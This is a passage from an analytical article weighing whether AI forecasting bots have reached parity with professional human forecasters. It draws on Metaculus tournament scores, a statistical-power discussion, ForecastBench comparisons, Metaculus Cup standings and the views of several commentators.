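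The survey results also differ between seasons. These are the correlations between score and four features that Metaculus measured in both fall 2025 and spring 2026.

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping forecasts within a maximum and minimum | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating how often similar events happen | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
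| Hours of development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The comparison is rough because the fall figures for two of the features cover only prize winners. Capping forecasts looked like the best predictor of success among the fall winners (p = 0.005), but the relationship disappeared the next season. Capping still makes sense because a bot that misreads a question can be very confident and wrong, which the log score penalizes heavily. But the surveys give little support to any particular cap or bot design.

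The evidence was more consistent for checking similar questions and markets. In fall 2025, 34% of prize winners and none of the other respondents did this, and in spring it had the second-highest correlation of the 33 features, at 0.34. It may work because it gives a bot access to human forecasts, in which case any improvement is weaker evidence of the bot's own judgement. TomL2bot's developer tried it in Q2 2025 and found it didn't help.

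### How many forecasts to combine

Bots commonly combine forecasts from several runs. In the Q2 2025 survey, developers who did this scored about 1,800 points more over the season than those who didn't (interval about 1,000 to 2,600). In spring 2026, the correlation between combining runs and score was slightly negative, at −0.19. Combining had become routine by then (86% of the fall 2025 winners did it), so the few who didn't were a poor comparison group.

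Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. In spring 2026, teams scored worse against the Pros as they grew beyond ten bots, until the score levelled off at around 50. Wilson found that in summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. As a team grows, weak bots eventually outnumber strong ones and have more influence on the median.

The summer team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by about as much as the nine selected bots had in Q3 2024, when the score was −11.3. The comparison is only approximate because the questions were different.

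## Do the results show that bots now match professional forecasters?

In both seasons of 2026, the best bots and the Pros scored about the same. The Pros are a strong human benchmark, and the questions covered subjects from elections and wars to sports and petrol prices. The argument for parity concludes from this that bots now forecast as well as the best people.

That conclusion would be wrong if there is a real gap that the scores don't show, if other people, or the Pros working differently, could forecast better than the Pros did, or if bots do worse on kinds of question that the tournaments leave out.

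### How large a gap the scores could hide

In its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus called the season a narrow win for the Pros and warned readers not to treat it as a tie. To show that bots match the Pros, Metaculus would have to rule out every gap large enough to matter, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't do that.

Pooling the two 2026 seasons gives a range of about −4 to 2 for the bots' true score. That rules out a gap as large as the early ones, but the Pros could still be two points better. A forecaster would lose two points on average by giving a fair coin a 40% or 60% chance of heads instead of 50%.

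The spring result gives an idea of how many questions it would take to detect such a gap. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions (about 18 points in spring) and d is the true gap.

| True gap | Shared questions needed | Seasons of 100 questions |
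|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 100 | 1 |
| 2 points | about 650 | 6 or 7 |
| 1 point | about 2,600 | 26 |

With three seasons a year, it would take more than two years to detect a two-point gap and nearly nine years to detect a one-point gap. A single season like spring would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a two-point lead. Summer was noisier, and if it also had about 100 shared questions, detecting a two-point gap at its noise level would take about 2,000 questions.

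The formula also assumes that the gap stays the same while Metaculus collects the questions. Bots change too fast for that, so it may never be possible to establish a one-point gap for any particular generation of bots. A gap that small wouldn't matter for most uses. Someone who wants to know the chances of an election result, for example, can treat two sources this close as about equally good.

### Ten bots, one bot and a plain model

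A close result between the teams doesn't show that any one bot is as good as the best Pros, and in summer 2026 four of the ten Pros still ranked above every bot. Someone who buys forecasts from a single AI company gets forecasts more like those of an individual bot than those of the bot team.

FutureEval's separate model leaderboard tests language models by running each one in a basic bot much like the Metac Bots. Metaculus updates the leaderboard continuously, adding a model once it has made enough forecasts. In May 2026 the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros. Metaculus extended the trend in a straight line and projected that these basic bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. It called the projection naive, and the date is sensitive to the assumed rate of improvement. At Metaculus's own estimate of 0.9 points a month, a 16-point gap would take about 18 months to close, until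 late 2027.

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, used the leaderboard to estimate the best bots' current score. He extended the trend to July and added nine months of progress to account for scaffolding. This put the best bots at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros, and implied that the bots would catch up in about six months. Several people in the field told him that nine months was too low an allowance for scaffolding.

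Alexander's estimate is for a single good bot, so it is compatible with the much smaller gap in the tournament. In spring, the top bot on its own scored about three points lower against the Pros than the team of ten bots.

### Whether the Pros are the best human benchmark

The Pros are ten strong forecasters who took the job, not necessarily the ten best in the world. They do have the advantage of discussing their forecasts with each other. Good Judgment, a company that provides clients with forecasts by superforecasters, argues that discussion and updating are essential to how its forecasters work. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) cites randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

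Time limited the Pros more. In spring they got about seven new questions a week and had three days for each. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. Its bot read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. With a couple of weeks per question, the Pros might find more of this kind of evidence, so the tournaments can't show whether bots match people with unlimited time.

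The Pros also use AI. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already rely on it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 ordinary people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. So the tournaments compare bots working alone with people using AI. If the two are equally accurate, the people add little or nothing on average to what a good set of bots can do. Pros without AI would presumably be less accurate, and the bots may have already passed them.

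Pros and bots may now start from similar research by AI tools, which could also help explain why the two teams' forecasts were much more alike in spring 2026 than in Q2 2025. But the forecasts would also have become more alike if the bots had improved, so the change doesn't show how much the Pros relied on AI.

### Questions that the tournaments leave out

The spring questions all concerned events due by the end of May, so nobody had to forecast more than about five months ahead. Good Judgment thinks this limits what Metaculus's results can show. It would prefer a contest with several time horizons and questions nominated by people who have decisions to make.

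Long-range questions are hard to include because the answers take so long to arrive. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement is reassuring, but they could all be wrong, and nobody can score them for years.

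The questions also need clear rules for deciding the answer, and many things people want to know are hard to put in that form. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes three areas where good results on ordinary questions may not carry over. Alexander wrote it in November after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasters.

One is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expected results from a new test within a few months.

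Causal questions are even harder, because a correct conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Suppose a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues after the election. A Democratic win would predict a bad economy without causing it. Nobody can rerun the election with a different winner to check, so the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times.

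The last area is AI progress, where top human and AI forecasters have both been too conservative. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, and that AI then solved one. This doesn't count against parity, since both sides made the same mistake, but it means a bot can match the best people and still forecast poorly.

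### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As with the Metaculus results, these p-values don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute considered parity more likely than an AI lead.

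Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8. Perfect foresight would score 100 on this index, and always answering 50% would score 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8.

The weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems answer now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and Alexander's November article still relied on the July comparison. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem, because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions at the same time.

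Both sides have complained about how ForecastBench sets up the contest. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the benchmark, thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it put one model against the median of a crowd. Both objections have merit, since taking a median helps the humans but doesn't replace discussion.

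Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. According to *The Copier Line*, an analysis of these questions, copying the market price would have scored better than 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, and none of them demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system ranks above the superforecasters on market questions, but this is weak evidence that it can forecast well without a market to consult.

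Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market, and says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight of them a year, so the sample is very small, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. It also said in July that Metaculus's Pros had won every season by a large margin. That was true of the results published by then, but Wilson published the much closer spring result in September.

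### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on about 50 questions. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and one of Preseen's bots came third. On August 20, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points and the human forecaster benshindel was second with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places.

These standings depend heavily on luck. In July, Alexander found that only two of the humans from the spring top ten were also in the summer top ten, along with two of the bots. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to 40th. Rankings against the whole field can also be misleading, because many people answer only a few questions. In spring, Metaculus's own basic bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, but also 33rd against just the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

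De Neufville regards the Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests, but he has changed his mind about the bots. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He now believes that human judgement matters less than he used to think, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long, and a bot has time to do that analysis. He also says that bots can be overconfident, misapply probability and fail to read some web pages. His work for Preseen gives him a reason to favour the bots, but his claim is modest.

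Alexander has made stronger claims for the bots. In July he thought the best people and the best bots were too close to rank, and guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and humans slightly better at everything else. In November he wrote that AI forecasters ["equal or beat"](https://www.astralcodexten.com/p/the-ai-forecasting-agenda) top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and a September report in *The Economist* on the Cup.

 

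The Metaculus tournaments fit the first half of Alexander's claim better than the second. The bot team has not yet finished a season ahead of the Pros, who still had a tiny lead in the summer results, published after his article.

### Whether there is much room above human level

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly people who work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that some events are partly random, which limits how accurate even a perfect forecaster could be, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

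Alexander disagrees with them in general but says he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He accepts that there is a limit but doubts anyone knows where it is. In a comment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he compares forecasting to predicting the weather. Nobody can do that six months ahead, but six-day forecasts are possible and have improved a great deal since 1990.

Under either view, bots should match professionals for now. They will then level off if people are near the limit, or overtake people if the limit is much higher. The bots' score rose by one point from spring to summer 2026, with a margin of error of about seven. At 0.9 points a month they would have gained three or four points, so the result fits both a plateau and steady progress.

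If the bots keep improving at the same pace, they would be about ten points ahead of the Pros after another year, and a season of 100 questions would probably be enough to detect a lead that large. This roughly matches Alexander's July estimate that the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive after two.

A clear bot lead would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, at least if it held on the geopolitical questions the prediction covers. A lasting tie would be harder to interpret, because the Pros' AI tools will improve too. If the Pros start from a good bot's forecast and change it only when they see a mistake, they will stay level with the bots however accurate the bots become.
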